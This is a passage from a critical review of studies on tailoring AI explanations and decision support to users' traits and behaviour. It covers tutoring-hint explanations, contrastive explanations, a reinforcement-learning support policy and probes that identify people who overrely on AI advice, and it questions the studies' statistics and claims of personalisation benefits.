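In the loan experiment by Cau and Spano, high and low scorers were about equally accurate, which conflicts with the large gap in the meal task. Cau and Spano suggest that the trait may matter less when a task is harder and less familiar, since each loan application had 11 facts to consider and most participants knew little about lending. As with the music recommendations, the trait may also matter mainly when people have to ask for an explanation or decide first, whereas the loan explanations were always on the screen. However, the explanations in the learning experiment were also always on the screen, and the trait did make a difference there.

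Other recent results are also inconsistent. According to Cau and Spano, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no effect of need for cognition on overreliance in hard mazes. Cau and Spano also cite two later experiments by Buçinca's group, one of which used reinforcement learning to choose support, as signs that need for cognition does not always predict accuracy, learning or reliance.

These studies are hard to compare because "low need for cognition" means something different in each. Researchers usually split their sample at the median, so the same person could be a low scorer among university students and a high scorer among crowd workers. Splitting also treats someone just below the median like someone at the bottom of the scale. Cau and Spano used a median split but warn that it can produce unequal groups and make results harder to reproduce.

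The loan experiment may be more informative about which explanation is best for everyone. Cau and Spano had expected SHAP charts to help most, but counterfactuals came slightly closer to a significant improvement in accuracy, with a p-value of .015 against the researchers' stricter threshold of .01. Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than SHAP charts, so a designer who relied on users' ratings might have rejected counterfactuals.

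In a follow-up analysis, Cau and Spano report that counterfactuals improved decisions overall but sometimes confused people when the AI was right, though their figures suggest a more favourable reading. They estimate that counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a right decision by 0.87, and that this effect was 0.84 smaller when the AI was right. In a model of this kind, 0.87 is normally the effect when the AI was wrong, which leaves an effect of 0.03 when it was right. If so, counterfactuals more than doubled the odds of a right decision when the AI was wrong and made almost no difference when it was right. Participants saw only three wrong predictions each, so the result needs replicating. If it held up, it would be a reason to show counterfactuals to both high and low scorers.

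### Skill and knowledge

Skill seems a more promising basis for tailoring than personality, because it affects what a person can do with an explanation. Conati and colleagues describe an experiment by Schaffer and colleagues (2019) in which an AI agent advised people playing a decision game. Explaining the agent's suggestions helped only people who had said they were not very good at the game.

This difference in effect size is not necessarily a crossover, because strong players might lose only a little time if they saw the explanations too. Schaffer and colleagues also relied on self-reported ability. A player who overrates herself might need the explanations most, but a system that asked about her skill would withhold them.

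Subject knowledge could also change which kind of explanation works best. Cau and Spano describe a 2022 study by Wang and Yin that compared four kinds. When people knew something about the task, explanations showing how much each fact contributed to the model's output met more of the researchers' goals, which included helping people understand the model and know when to trust it. The best kind would depend on knowledge only if another kind worked better for people without it.

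People who use a system for different purposes can want different explanations. *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) describes a study by Kim and colleagues in which patients with a speech impairment and their clinicians both saw a short and a detailed explanation from a simulated system. Patients preferred the short one and clinicians the detailed one. A designer could tell these two groups apart without a questionnaire, but their preferences do not show that either group made better decisions with the explanation it preferred.

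A machine learning engineer can probably read a SHAP chart of a loan application but may not know what makes a borrower reliable. People who know AI might therefore need a different kind of explanation from people who know the subject, but Nimmo's and Khadar's studies could not test this because each used only one kind of explanation.

### A tutor that explains its hints

The clearest reported crossover in learning comes from Cristina Conati's research on a tutoring program that teaches university students an algorithm for solving constraint satisfaction problems, in which every choice has to obey a set of rules. One example is drawing up a timetable in which no teacher has two classes at once. The program tracks how each student uses its tools. If a student's actions resemble those of earlier students who learned little, it gives her a hint, such as to use the reset button less.

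Conati, Barral and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, added a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" Clicking it opened the first of six pages of text and diagrams, which explained why the program had classified the student as learning poorly and how it had chosen the hint. The pages did not teach the algorithm, so if they helped students learn, they probably did so indirectly, for instance by making students more willing to follow the hints.

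The researchers recruited 72 students and gave some of them access to the explanations. They left out 25 students who never received a hint and six who could have opened an explanation but did not, which left 24 who had seen explanations and 17 who had no access to them. Leaving out the six makes the comparison less fair, because the group without access still included students who would not have opened an explanation.

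On average, explanations made little difference to learning. Students who saw them achieved 49% of the possible improvement between tests before and after the session, compared with 45% for students who didn't. But those who saw explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and more often wanted them again.

The researchers then looked at 11 traits. Students with high need for cognition spent more time looking at the explanations, but the study did not find that this trait changed how much students learned from them. Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations than without, while more conscientious students tended to learn less. Explanations also made the hints less confusing for good readers and more confusing for poor ones.

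Both reversals are the kind of crossover that tailoring needs, but the evidence for them is weak. The p-value for conscientiousness was .035, but even if none of the 11 traits had mattered, there would have been about a 43% chance of at least one passing the usual .05 threshold. The result for reading skill was stronger (p = .0016), but it came from testing 11 traits against nine questions about the hints, and a strict correction for those 99 tests would require a p-value below about .0005.

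The reading result is at least easy to explain, because the pages contained a lot of text. But if shorter pages with more diagrams were just as clear to good readers, the program could give them to everyone, without any tailoring. *Toward Personalized XAI* proposes investigating such pages for poor readers only.

### Redesigning explanations for students who ignore them

Conati and two colleagues used these findings to design explanations for students low in both need for cognition and conscientiousness. Students low in conscientiousness seemed to learn more from explanations, while students low in need for cognition tended to skip them, so the researchers reasoned that students low in both might benefit from a push to read them.

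Bahel and colleagues kept the content of the explanations the same but changed how students encountered them. The first page now opened automatically beside each hint. If a student tried to close it within 27 seconds, she saw a message about the value of reading on and could then choose whether to close it. The researchers set this threshold at the median time that students with high need for cognition had spent on the explanations in the 2021 study.

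The researchers recruited 39 students who scored below the 2021 medians on both traits. This requirement excluded about 70% of the students who would otherwise have qualified. Twenty-three students used the redesigned version, and 16 used the original, in which students had to click to see an explanation. Three students in the redesigned group received no hints, so the analysis began with 20 students in that group and 16 in the original group.

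The redesign got students to look at the explanations more. With the original version, seven of the 16 students opened any explanation, and three went beyond the first page. With the new version, 14 of the 20 chose to go beyond the first page. Eye-tracking showed that students using the new version spent an average of 34.1 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 6.6 seconds for those using the original.

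Most of this probably came from opening the page automatically. Ten students saw the box asking them to stay, and seven dismissed it. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds on an earlier explanation, so they may not have needed to read it again.

The reported effect on learning was very large. Students with the redesigned version achieved 70% of the greatest possible improvement, compared with 20% for students with the original. The difference was 2.88 standard deviations, so over 99% of students with the old version would learn less than a typical student with the new one. In the 2021 study, providing explanations rather than none had raised learning by only four points.

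Such a large effect from opening a window automatically is hard to believe without a replication. The group with the original version did unusually badly, learning less than half as much as the 2021 students who had no explanations, though those students included people with higher scores on both traits. Bahel and colleagues also do not report whether they assigned students to the two groups at random.

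It is also unclear whether reading the explanations caused the extra learning. Across all students, those who looked at explanations for longer learned more (a correlation of 0.5). But the redesigned group both looked for longer and learned more, so combining the groups would produce a correlation even if reading made no difference within either one. Two students with the original version spent far longer on the later pages than anyone else in their group, and both learned very little.

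Even if the whole effect is real, the trial does not show that tailoring works. All the students were low in both traits, so the trial compared two versions for only one kind of student. More conscientious students might also have learned more with the new version, in which case the program should give it to everyone. The 2021 results suggest that they might have learned less, but testing this would require giving both versions to both kinds of student. The researchers also sorted students with questionnaires, so the trial did not test whether the program could identify the right students by itself.

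### Preferred explanations and effective explanations

In *Personalized XAI (Explainable AI)*, slides for a 2024 keynote talk, Conati presents two other trials as similar successes. In one, Hostetter and colleagues (2023) tailored the explanations in a program that teaches probability. The program could suggest that a student solve the next problem alone, work on it with the program, or watch the program solve it. It then explained in a sentence why the suggestion was useful, with one wording for students who wanted to learn as much as possible and another for students who wanted to finish efficiently. Bahel and colleagues report that these explanations improved learning. But to show that the tailoring helped, researchers would need evidence that each group learned more from its own wording than from the other group's.

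In the other trial, Millecamp and colleagues (2022) tailored explanations of song recommendations to three traits: need for cognition, openness and musical expertise. They varied whether the explanation appeared automatically and whether it included graphs. People with less musical expertise preferred text alone, and people low in openness preferred versions with graphs. Conati cites the trial as evidence "that the personalization works". The results Bahel and colleagues describe are preferences. These matter for song recommendations, where the aim is enjoyment, but they are a poor guide to explanations for a loan officer or a doctor.

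In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), participants guided a self-driving car through a simulated city while on-screen prompts from the car suggested which way to go. After a practice task, they completed two tasks that let the system adjust to them. The study then compared a version of the system that gave people the explanations they preferred with one that balanced their preferences against how well they performed.

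People with the balanced version reached their destination in significantly fewer steps than people whose explanations followed their preferences. They were also significantly better at spotting wrong directions than both that group and people without personalised explanations. Yet people rated the version that followed their preferences more favourably in yes-or-no ratings, so a company that chose between the two systems by asking its customers could easily pick the worse one.

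The result for steps compares two personalised systems. It shows that a system should not personalise by preference alone, but it doesn't show whether personalisation beats giving everyone the same kind of good explanation. The result for wrong directions is more relevant to that question, because it includes people who got no personalisation. But it would show a gain from personalisation only if those people saw the single kind of explanation that worked best on average.

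### Anticipating a common mistake

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested explanations that compare the AI's answer with a mistake many people would make. These explanations take account of what people are likely to think but don't distinguish between individuals, so every reader gets the same warning about the same common error.

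Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old woman who enjoyed indoor group activities and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. An ordinary explanation listed all the reasons Pilates suited her. According to the contrastive one, many people would choose resistance training, which might build more muscle, but Pilates would do more for her flexibility.

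To produce these explanations, the researchers built two models that scored how well each exercise suited a person, using the same considerations, such as intensity, muscle building and flexibility. One model learned how much weight to give each consideration from an expert's choices, and it supplied the right answer. The other learned the weights from ordinary people's choices, and it supplied the wrong answer that people were most likely to give.

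The system then compared the two exercises using the expert's weights. In an invented example, suppose Pilates scored one point for building muscle and three for flexibility, resistance training scored two and zero, and the two tied on everything else. The explanation would mention only that resistance training is better for building muscle and Pilates is better for flexibility. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, turned such differences into prose and added any everyday knowledge the reader needed.

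After excluding people who seemed inattentive or confused, the researchers analysed results from 628. Participants chose exercises for five people without help, then for 14 people with one form of support, and then for another five without help. The simulated AI was right about ten of the 14. On the other four, it recommended the common mistake. These were the average scores on the last five, adjusted for how well people had done on the first five:

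| Support during the 14 decisions | Right answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| **No AI** | 32% |
| **Ordinary explanation** | 39% |
| **Contrast with a random exercise** | 41% |
| **Contrast with the person's own first answer** | 43% |
| **Contrast with the common mistake** | 47% |

Contrasting the AI's answer with the common mistake taught people significantly more than an ordinary explanation did, without making their decisions less accurate while the AI was helping them. This result fits the finding that people learn little from a recommendation with an ordinary explanation. The gain was only eight points on a five-question test, and the researchers did not check whether it lasted.

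The advantage over a random contrast fell just short of statistical significance, but Buçinca and colleagues take it as a sign that explanations are more useful when they are based on better predictions of what someone will think. They suggest that models of individual users might do better still.

Their own results give little support for that. One group answered first and then saw the AI's choice contrasted with their own, which fits the individual more closely than any prediction could. They did not learn significantly more than people given ordinary explanations. Compared with people who saw the common mistake, they showed no significant difference in learning but felt less competent and less in control.

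This experiment did not cleanly test individual fit, because deciding before seeing the explanation may have caused the worse ratings and changed how participants read it. Participants whose first answer matched the AI's also saw an ordinary explanation instead of a contrast. A fairer test would use each participant's earlier answers to predict their likely mistake, then show the contrast before they decided. Comparing these contrasts with ones based on the common mistake would show what knowing the individual adds.

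## Support chosen by reinforcement learning from a user's traits and the case

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) built a system that picks a form of support for each decision, based on both the person and the case. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action to take in each situation. Several of the researchers also worked on the contrastive explanations, and both projects used exercise choices as a test. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, announced the journal version in 2026, presenting it as a sign that adapting AI to individual users could reduce overreliance.

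The system made people more accurate, but the researchers told it whether the AI was right, information no deployed system has. It is also unclear from their experiments how much of the gain came from fitting support to the person.

### The task and the four forms of support

Participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. Daniel, for example, is a 31-year-old cook who is obese, gets little exercise, and wants to lose weight and become more flexible. One set contains pilates, yoga and tai chi, and the other contains running, dancing and rope skipping. An exercise scientist on the research team decided which set was better for each of 44 such people. The answer always depended on one of four concepts: intensity, the person's goal, a medical condition or safety. Daniel's case depends on his goal, because the second set would not make him more flexible.

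The system could offer four forms of support:

- no help
- an explanation only, such as "pilates supports flexibility goals"
- a recommendation with that explanation
- help on demand, where a button revealed the recommendation and explanation

The researchers simulated the AI and chose which questions it would get wrong. On those questions, it recommended the worse set and gave a true but unhelpful reason, for example that running would let Daniel reach the highest intensity he could manage.

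### How the system learned what to show

The system described each situation, or "state", by five facts:

- whether the participant was high or low in need for cognition, again split at the median
- which of the four concepts the question turned on
- whether the AI was right
- whether the participant had so far been right on at least 60% of the questions about this concept
- whether the participant had got most of the first three questions right without help

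The concept has four possible values and the other facts have two each, which makes 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 states.

To collect training data, the researchers gave 142 people 33 questions each. For 24 of the questions, they chose the form of support more or less at random. A participant received the same form for four questions about a concept and then answered a test question about that concept without help. This showed how each form affected both the current answer and later learning.

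They combined the two in a single reward:

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, d is the same for the later test answer, and λ sets how much learning counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people answer correctly 80% of the time now and 50% later when given a recommendation, and 65% now and 70% later when given only an explanation. If λ is 0, the recommendation scores 0.80 and the explanation 0.65. If λ is 0.5, the recommendation scores 0.65 and the explanation 0.675.

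The researchers used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect from giving support a in state s. For each decision in the data, it moves the estimate a little towards what actually happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term in square brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a new one. The new estimate is the reward just received plus γ times the best value available in the next state, s′. The factor γ sets how much the future counts. The step size, α, sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new one. It started at 0.1 and shrank with each of 200 passes through the data. The finished policy is a rule that assigns each state the form of support with the highest estimate.

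| Aim | λ | γ |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy now** | 0 | 0 |
| **Learning** | 1 | 0.99 |
| **Both (second experiment only)** | 0.5 | 0 |

Buçinca and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits this problem because it can account for how help changes a person's later behaviour. But with γ at 0, the accuracy policy is based only on immediate rewards. Its estimates are roughly the share of people who answered correctly in each state with each form of support. Simpler methods could also calculate this, such as a contextual bandit, which learns only from the immediate result of each choice. *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* describes Modiste, a tool that uses bandits to learn a separate policy for each person, with no prior information about them.

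### From one state to one form of support

Suppose a participant with a low need for cognition reaches Daniel's question, and the AI is about to wrongly recommend running. She has correctly answered one of three earlier questions about goals, and one of her first three questions overall. Her state is therefore low need for cognition, a question about goals, a wrong AI recommendation, low accuracy on this concept and low initial knowledge.

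Suppose that during training, the table's estimate for a recommendation with an explanation in this state was 0.40 (all values in this example are invented). The next matching record came from a man who followed a wrong recommendation, so his reward was 0. On the first pass, the estimate fell to 0.40 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.40) = 0.36. If he had answered correctly, it would have risen to 0.46.

After all 200 passes, the estimates might be 0.58 for no help, 0.55 for help on demand, 0.37 for a recommendation with an explanation and 0.30 for an explanation alone. The accuracy policy would then give the participant no help, and she would judge Daniel's case by herself.

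The learning policy would instead score the man's record by his later test answer. If he answered correctly and the best estimate for his next state was 8, the target would be 1 + 0.99 × 8 = 8.92, and an old estimate of 8.50 would rise to about 8.54. These values exceed 1 because they add up rewards over the remaining questions.

The real estimates came from few decisions. The AI was wrong on six of each person's 24 supported questions, which gave 852 decisions in total. These were spread across 32 states with four forms of support each, so each combination had about seven decisions on average. With so few, luck must have determined some of the system's choices, although the policy as a whole could still work well.

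### Two experiments

In the first experiment, 316 people answered 21 questions with support, and the AI was right on 15 of them (71.4%). Some participants received the accuracy policy and some the learning policy, each in the version trained for their level of need for cognition. The rest saw a recommendation with an explanation every time. Everyone also took tests without help before and after. The table shows the average share of right answers during the supported questions ("with help") and on the final test ("afterwards"):

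| Support | High scorers, with help | High scorers, afterwards | Low scorers, with help | Low scorers, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy policy** | 75% | 61% | 70% | 56% |
| **Learning policy** | 66% | 61% | 68% | 66% |
| **Constant recommendations** | 67% | 63% | 65% | 64% |

The accuracy policy beat constant recommendations in both groups (p = .0003 for high scorers and .01 for low scorers). High scorers did better with it than the AI alone or similar people working alone, who were right 59% of the time.

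The second experiment had 964 participants and 15 supported questions, of which the AI got 11 right (73.3%). It added the combined policy, a condition with explanations only, and a condition in which the system picked the form of support at random:

| Support | High scorers, with help | High scorers, afterwards | Low scorers, with help | Low scorers, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy policy** | 75% | 63% | 77% | 62% |
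| **Combined policy** | 72% | 64% | 73% | 62% |
| **Learning policy** | 67% | 60% | 68% | 62% |
| **Random support** | 68% | 65% | 68% | 62% |
| **Explanations only** | 69% | 62% | 70% | 66% |
| **Constant recommendations** | 69% | 63% | 67% | 58% |

The accuracy policy again beat constant recommendations in both groups, and it also beat explanations only, random support and the learning policy. Its advantage over random support rules out the possibility that people simply do better when the form of support varies.

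The evidence for complementarity is weaker. Harvard SEAS reports it "in many cases", but the paper claims it only for high scorers in the first experiment and low scorers in the second. The paper gives a standard error of 3 percentage points for each group's average accuracy, so with the margin of error the ranges are about 69% to 81% for the first group and 71% to 83% for the second. Both ranges include the AI's own accuracy, yet the paper reports both groups' advantages over the AI as significant, which is hard to reconcile with those standard errors.

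### What the system gained from knowing when the AI was wrong

The accuracy policy worked largely by hiding bad advice. This is how many of the 16 states of each kind it assigned to each form of support:

| Support chosen | High scorers, AI right | High scorers, AI wrong | Low scorers, AI right | Low scorers, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No help** | 1 | 13 | 2 | 6 |
| **On demand** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
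| **Explanation only** | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| **Recommendation with explanation** | 9 | 2 | 9 | 1 |

Hiding bad advice could account for most of the accuracy policy's gain over constant recommendations, which was eight points for high scorers and five for low scorers. Across the first experiment, people who saw a wrong recommendation with an explanation chose the right set 37% of the time. If high scorers could get 59% of those questions right on their own, hiding the advice would add 22 points on the 28.6% of questions where the AI was wrong, or about six points overall.

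A deployed system would have to estimate whether the AI was right. Suppose it hid the advice whenever it flagged an error, and it flagged 60% of the AI's errors but also 20% of its right answers. By the same rough figures, high scorers with constant recommendations were right about 79% of the time when the AI was right, so hiding correct advice would lower their accuracy in those cases by about 20 points. The overall gain would fall from six points to about one.

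The comparison with the AI alone is also unfair because the system had information about when the AI was wrong. Each question had only two possible answers, so the system could have been right every time by recommending the other answer whenever the AI was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the design is unrealistic, but argue that it removes a possible source of confusion and makes them more confident in their findings. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to test whether choosing support case by case can work at all, but it makes the size of the gain weak evidence of what to expect in real use. They also cite Noti and Chen, and Ma and colleagues, who report complementarity with systems that use a model of the human decision-maker to judge when advice would help.

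The system also had the unusual advantage of immediate feedback on whether each answer was right, so it could track how well a participant understood each concept. Buçinca and colleagues note that a doctor may have to wait for more tests or the patient's outcome to learn whether a decision was right. They argue that this feedback would still be valuable when it arrived, and that reinforcement learning is designed for delayed rewards. But their accuracy policy did not use delayed rewards, and a system without up-to-date information about a person's skill might choose worse support in the meantime.

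### Whether fitting support to the person helped

To test whether need for cognition affected the policies, the researchers randomly relabelled the 142 people in the training data as high or low scorers 1,000 times, training new policies each time. If the trait did not matter, the policies for high and low scorers should have differed no more with the real labels than with random ones.

The two groups' policies did not differ significantly for accuracy, since random labels produced a larger difference about 10% of the time (p = .10). They did differ significantly for learning, where random labels produced a larger difference only 0.2% of the time (p = .002). The learning policy gave low scorers explanations alone in 16 of their 32 states, compared with one state for high scorers. It gave high scorers a recommendation with an explanation in 17 states, compared with three for low scorers.

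Even the visible difference between the accuracy policies may have mattered little. When the AI was wrong, high scorers usually got no help, while low scorers got either no help or help on demand. In the training data, low scorers opened on-demand help only 21% of the time, compared with 52% for high scorers, so low scorers who were offered it usually decided without seeing the bad advice. The policy withheld advice or offered it only on demand in 12 of 16 states for low scorers and 13 of 16 for high scorers.

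A significant difference between the learning policies still would not show that tailoring helps people learn. To test that, researchers would need to give some high scorers the low scorers' policy and vice versa, but in both experiments everyone who received a trained policy got the one for their own group. Nobody received a policy that left need for cognition out of its states. Such a policy would have only 32 states, and so about twice as much data for each one. If it worked equally well, the questionnaire would not be needed to choose support.

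The second experiment does allow a limited check of whether tailoring helps, because it tested explanations only and constant recommendations in both groups. For accuracy, both groups did at least as well with explanations only, so tailoring would gain nothing over giving them to everyone. For learning, high scorers did one point better with constant recommendations, and low scorers did eight points better with explanations only. If the groups were equally large, giving each its better form would average 64.5%, compared with 64% for giving everyone explanations only. That half-point gain comes entirely from the one-point difference among high scorers and could easily be due to chance.

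The other two facts about the person, initial knowledge and accuracy on the current concept, may still help. A person who understands safety but not intensity may need different help with each. But the researchers did not test a policy without these facts, so how much the facts contribute is also unknown.

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that support should respond to the context, the individual and the aim. Their results back up adapting to the context, if the system can tell when the AI is likely to be wrong. They also argue that the approach is likely to work on other tasks, because earlier research suggests that whether people get advice, and what type, matters more than the task. That conflicts with the experiments by Cohen and colleagues, where the effect of written explanations differed greatly between tasks.

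### Accuracy now and learning for later

The support that helps people most now may teach them little. Designers can use the reward formula to balance accuracy against learning, but the experiments do not establish how much of one people must give up to gain the other.

The clearest sign of a conflict came from low scorers in the first experiment. They got 56% of the final test right after using the accuracy policy and 66% after using the learning policy (p = .02, adjusted for their earlier scores). But low scorers given constant recommendations got 64%, so the learning policy did not clearly teach them more than ordinary support. The difference between the two policies may have arisen because the accuracy policy taught them less. One possible explanation is that people learn little when the system hides all help, but the paper does not test this.

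The conflict did not reappear in the second experiment, where low scorers got 62% right after either policy. High scorers showed no benefit from the learning policy in either experiment. In the second, their average after using it was the lowest of the six conditions, though not significantly. The combined policy came close to the accuracy policy in both groups, but since no policy reliably improved learning, this does not show it achieved both aims.

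Buçinca and colleagues give two main reasons for the weak results. Researchers know of few forms of support that help people learn from AI, so the system had little to choose from. The second experiment also gave people less practice, with 15 supported questions instead of 21. An earlier version of the paper, *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), adds that the explanations taught facts about exercises but not how to weigh a person's goals against their preferences.

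All of these are plausible. To address the last, the researchers propose adding their contrastive explanations, which do cover such trade-offs, as another option. Choosing the best option will not help people learn much if none of the options teaches them well.

People's impressions of how much they had learned would not have helped to set the balance. In the second experiment, high scorers rated their learning at 3.92 out of 5 with the accuracy policy and 3.56 with constant recommendations, but both groups got 63% of the final test right. Buçinca and colleagues want users rather than managers to choose the system's aims. Users could decide how much they value learning, but they would need test results to know whether they were learning.

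### Explanations that taught people and misled them

When the AI was wrong in the first experiment, people chose the wrong set 72% of the time with an explanation alone, compared with 63% with a recommendation and explanation. This was unexpected. Researchers had suggested that people overrely on AI because they don't think about its advice, so support that makes them think should improve learning and reduce overreliance.

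The researchers therefore compared the two forms directly in the second experiment. Low scorers got 66% of the final test right after explanations only and 58% after constant recommendations (p = .04). They also chose the wrong set more often when the AI was wrong (76% against 59%, also p = .04). Neither difference was significant among high scorers. The learning result is fragile, because a stricter analysis that adjusted for comparisons among all six conditions found no significant differences.

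Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people can think carefully about a misleading explanation and still find it convincing. This fits the design of the task, in which the AI's explanation was true even when its answer was wrong. For example, someone who reads that running would let Daniel reach a high intensity learns a fact that may help on a later question about intensity. But the explanation also draws her attention to intensity when Daniel's goal is flexibility, so she may choose running for him.

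The researchers also acknowledge that participants may have treated the explanation as a recommendation, since it praised an exercise from only one of the two sets. The overall scores fit this reading, because they imply that when the AI was right, low scorers answered correctly about 87% of the time with explanations only and 77% with constant recommendations. With explanations only, low scorers seem to have followed the AI's hints more whether it was right or wrong, and because it was usually right, they were slightly more accurate overall (70% against 67%).

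## Support that adapts to how a user behaves

A system can watch what people do instead of asking them about themselves. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, deliberately gave people wrong advice and noted who followed it. They then gave those people, whom they call overreliers, different support from everyone else, which made the overreliers more accurate. But the results suggest that everyone else would have done at least as well with the overreliers' support, in which case there was no need to tell the two groups apart.

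### Prescribing medicine to aliens

Participants had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many fictional aliens as they could. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of puzzle. In its example, an alien has thirst, vomiting, bloating, a migraine and brain fog. Under one rule, brain fog leads to low blood pressure. Under another, an alien with low blood pressure, a migraine, thirst and bloating can take tranquillisers. Vitamins would also work but treat fewer of the symptoms. The best medicine earned one point, a second-best one like vitamins half a point, and a wrong one nothing.

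The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. It gave one intermediate step, such as low blood pressure, as its explanation. Participants either saw the advice immediately, saw it after giving a first answer, or got no advice.

The 2024 study tested 316 people with and without timers on the screen. With timers, people who always saw the advice first took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 55 seconds for people who decided first. The advice-first group also followed bad advice more often (59% against 44%), but the two groups were about equally accurate.

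Swaroop and colleagues found that people who followed bad AI advice in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so in the next ten. With timers, the half who followed bad advice less were more accurate than both the AI and people working alone, but the other half, the overreliers, were not. This was still true when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and measured accuracy in the rest of the session. Overreliers scored 70% on hard puzzles when they decided before seeing the advice and 55% when they saw the advice first. The researchers concluded that the two groups might need different help.

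The habit was less stable when conditions changed. In another experiment in the same study, 159 people completed five-minute blocks, only some of which had timers. People's behaviour in an opening block without timers did not predict whether they overrelied later (p = .64).

### Testing people with wrong advice

A deployed system cannot count how often someone follows bad advice, because it has no way to identify which advice is bad. In the 2025 study, Swaroop and colleagues therefore added probe questions, puzzles where the AI deliberately recommended a wrong medicine. They showed these to 147 people during the first ten minutes, starting with the third puzzle and then every fourth one. Participants did not know which puzzles were probes.

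Easy probes identified overreliers better than hard ones did (p = .015). The researchers had expected this, because on a hard puzzle even a careful person may accept a wrong answer. Whether people saw the advice before or after their first answer made no significant difference.

After two probes, about six minutes in, the researchers could identify overreliers with 92% accuracy. Guessing would have been right about half the time, since they defined overreliers as the half of participants who followed bad advice most. Adding response times, general reliance and personality scores did not improve the prediction.

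The 92% figure may be too high. The paper's introduction describes it as predicting behaviour on later puzzles, but its methods define an overrelier by behaviour in the first ten minutes, which included the probes. If the probes counted, the researchers were partly using people's answers to predict those same answers. The figure also seems to come from the best type of probe, which only about 37 people saw. With so few people, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 97%.

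### A policy for each group

The researchers then used data from the 2024 study to choose support for each group. For each kind of puzzle, they picked the form that had led to the most accurate decisions, or the quickest form if accuracy was similar:

| Puzzle | Overreliers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **AI certain, easy puzzle** | Advice first | Decide first, then see advice |
| **AI certain, hard puzzle** | Advice first | Advice first |
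| **AI uncertain, easy puzzle** | No advice | Advice first |
| **AI uncertain, hard puzzle** | No advice | Advice first |

Advice may help a careful person even when the AI is uncertain. If the AI suggests the wrong medicine, they can check it against the rules, which may solve part of the puzzle.

In these experiments, "uncertain" meant that the AI's advice was wrong, and "certain" meant that it recommended the best or second-best medicine. The policy for overreliers therefore hid every wrong recommendation. As in the reinforcement-learning study, the system had information about the AI's errors that no real system has.

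The main test of these policies had 526 participants. Everyone received a random mix of support until they had answered two probes. Each person then received one of four kinds of support for the rest of the session: the policy for their group, the policy for the other group (which the researchers call "maladaptive"), advice first on every puzzle, or more of the random mix. The table shows how far people's average scores were above or below the AI's:

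| Support after the probes | Overreliers | Everyone else | All participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own group's policy** | +0.03 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
| **Other group's policy** | −0.03 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| **Advice always first** | −0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |
| **Random mix** | −0.10 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

Across all participants, the personalised policy brought no significant gain (p = .11). Overreliers did significantly better with their own policy than with any alternative, scoring six points higher than those who always saw the advice first (p = .006). The other participants did about equally well with every policy, though their average was lowest with the one designed for them.

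### One policy for everyone

Swapping the policies tests whether tailoring helped. Overreliers scored 0.03 above the AI with their own policy. Everyone else scored 0.05 above it with their own policy and 0.08 above it with the overreliers' policy. Giving everyone the overreliers' policy would therefore have raised the average margin over the AI from about 0.041 to about 0.057, based on the 226 overreliers and 272 others implied by the paper's statistics.

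Swaroop and colleagues do not report this calculation, and the difference could be due to chance. For people who were not overreliers, the margin of error on the three-point advantage runs from about −2.5 to 8.5 points. In the smaller experiment with 147 people, where the policies applied only in the last ten minutes, this group did three points worse with the overreliers' policy than with their own, with an even wider margin of error. In the larger experiment, a single policy did at least as well as separate ones, but the results don't prove that it is better.

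The gain-from-tailoring formula gives zero for choosing between these two policies, because the overreliers' policy had the higher average in both groups. A designer could also show advice first to everyone who was not an overrelier, since they scored 0.09 that way. This would raise the overall average by about half a point, far too little for the experiment to detect.

The overreliers' policy was also quicker for everyone else, who took 39.8 seconds per puzzle with it and 50.6 seconds with their own policy (p = .0002). They also found the advice from the overreliers' policy significantly more helpful.

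The paper concludes that overreliers benefit from different support than other people. A more cautious reading is that hiding bad advice helps everyone, but helps overreliers more because bad advice harms them more.

### Why personality was a poor substitute

The links between overreliance and personality differed between experiments, so a short questionnaire may not identify overreliers reliably enough to replace the system's probes. In the experiment with 147 people, overreliers had lower need for cognition and lower openness. In the larger experiment, neither link was significant, but overreliers were more agreeable. They also scored lower on actively open-minded thinking, a measure of willingness to consider other opinions, which the smaller experiment did not measure.

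The paper reports in a results heading that overreliers scored higher on neuroticism, but in the text below it that they scored lower. The text is probably right, because it gives a negative coefficient and the 2024 study found a weak link in the same direction. The strength of all these links is unclear, because the paper calls its coefficients correlations, but a correlation of 0.41 among 147 people would have a far smaller p-value than the reported .038.

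In both experiments, overreliers reported afterwards that they had put less effort into the task and felt they had less choice about doing it than other participants did. The researchers suggest that overreliance depends partly on the task and on how someone feels that day, so a system would have to measure it again in each new setting.

### How early support changed later behaviour

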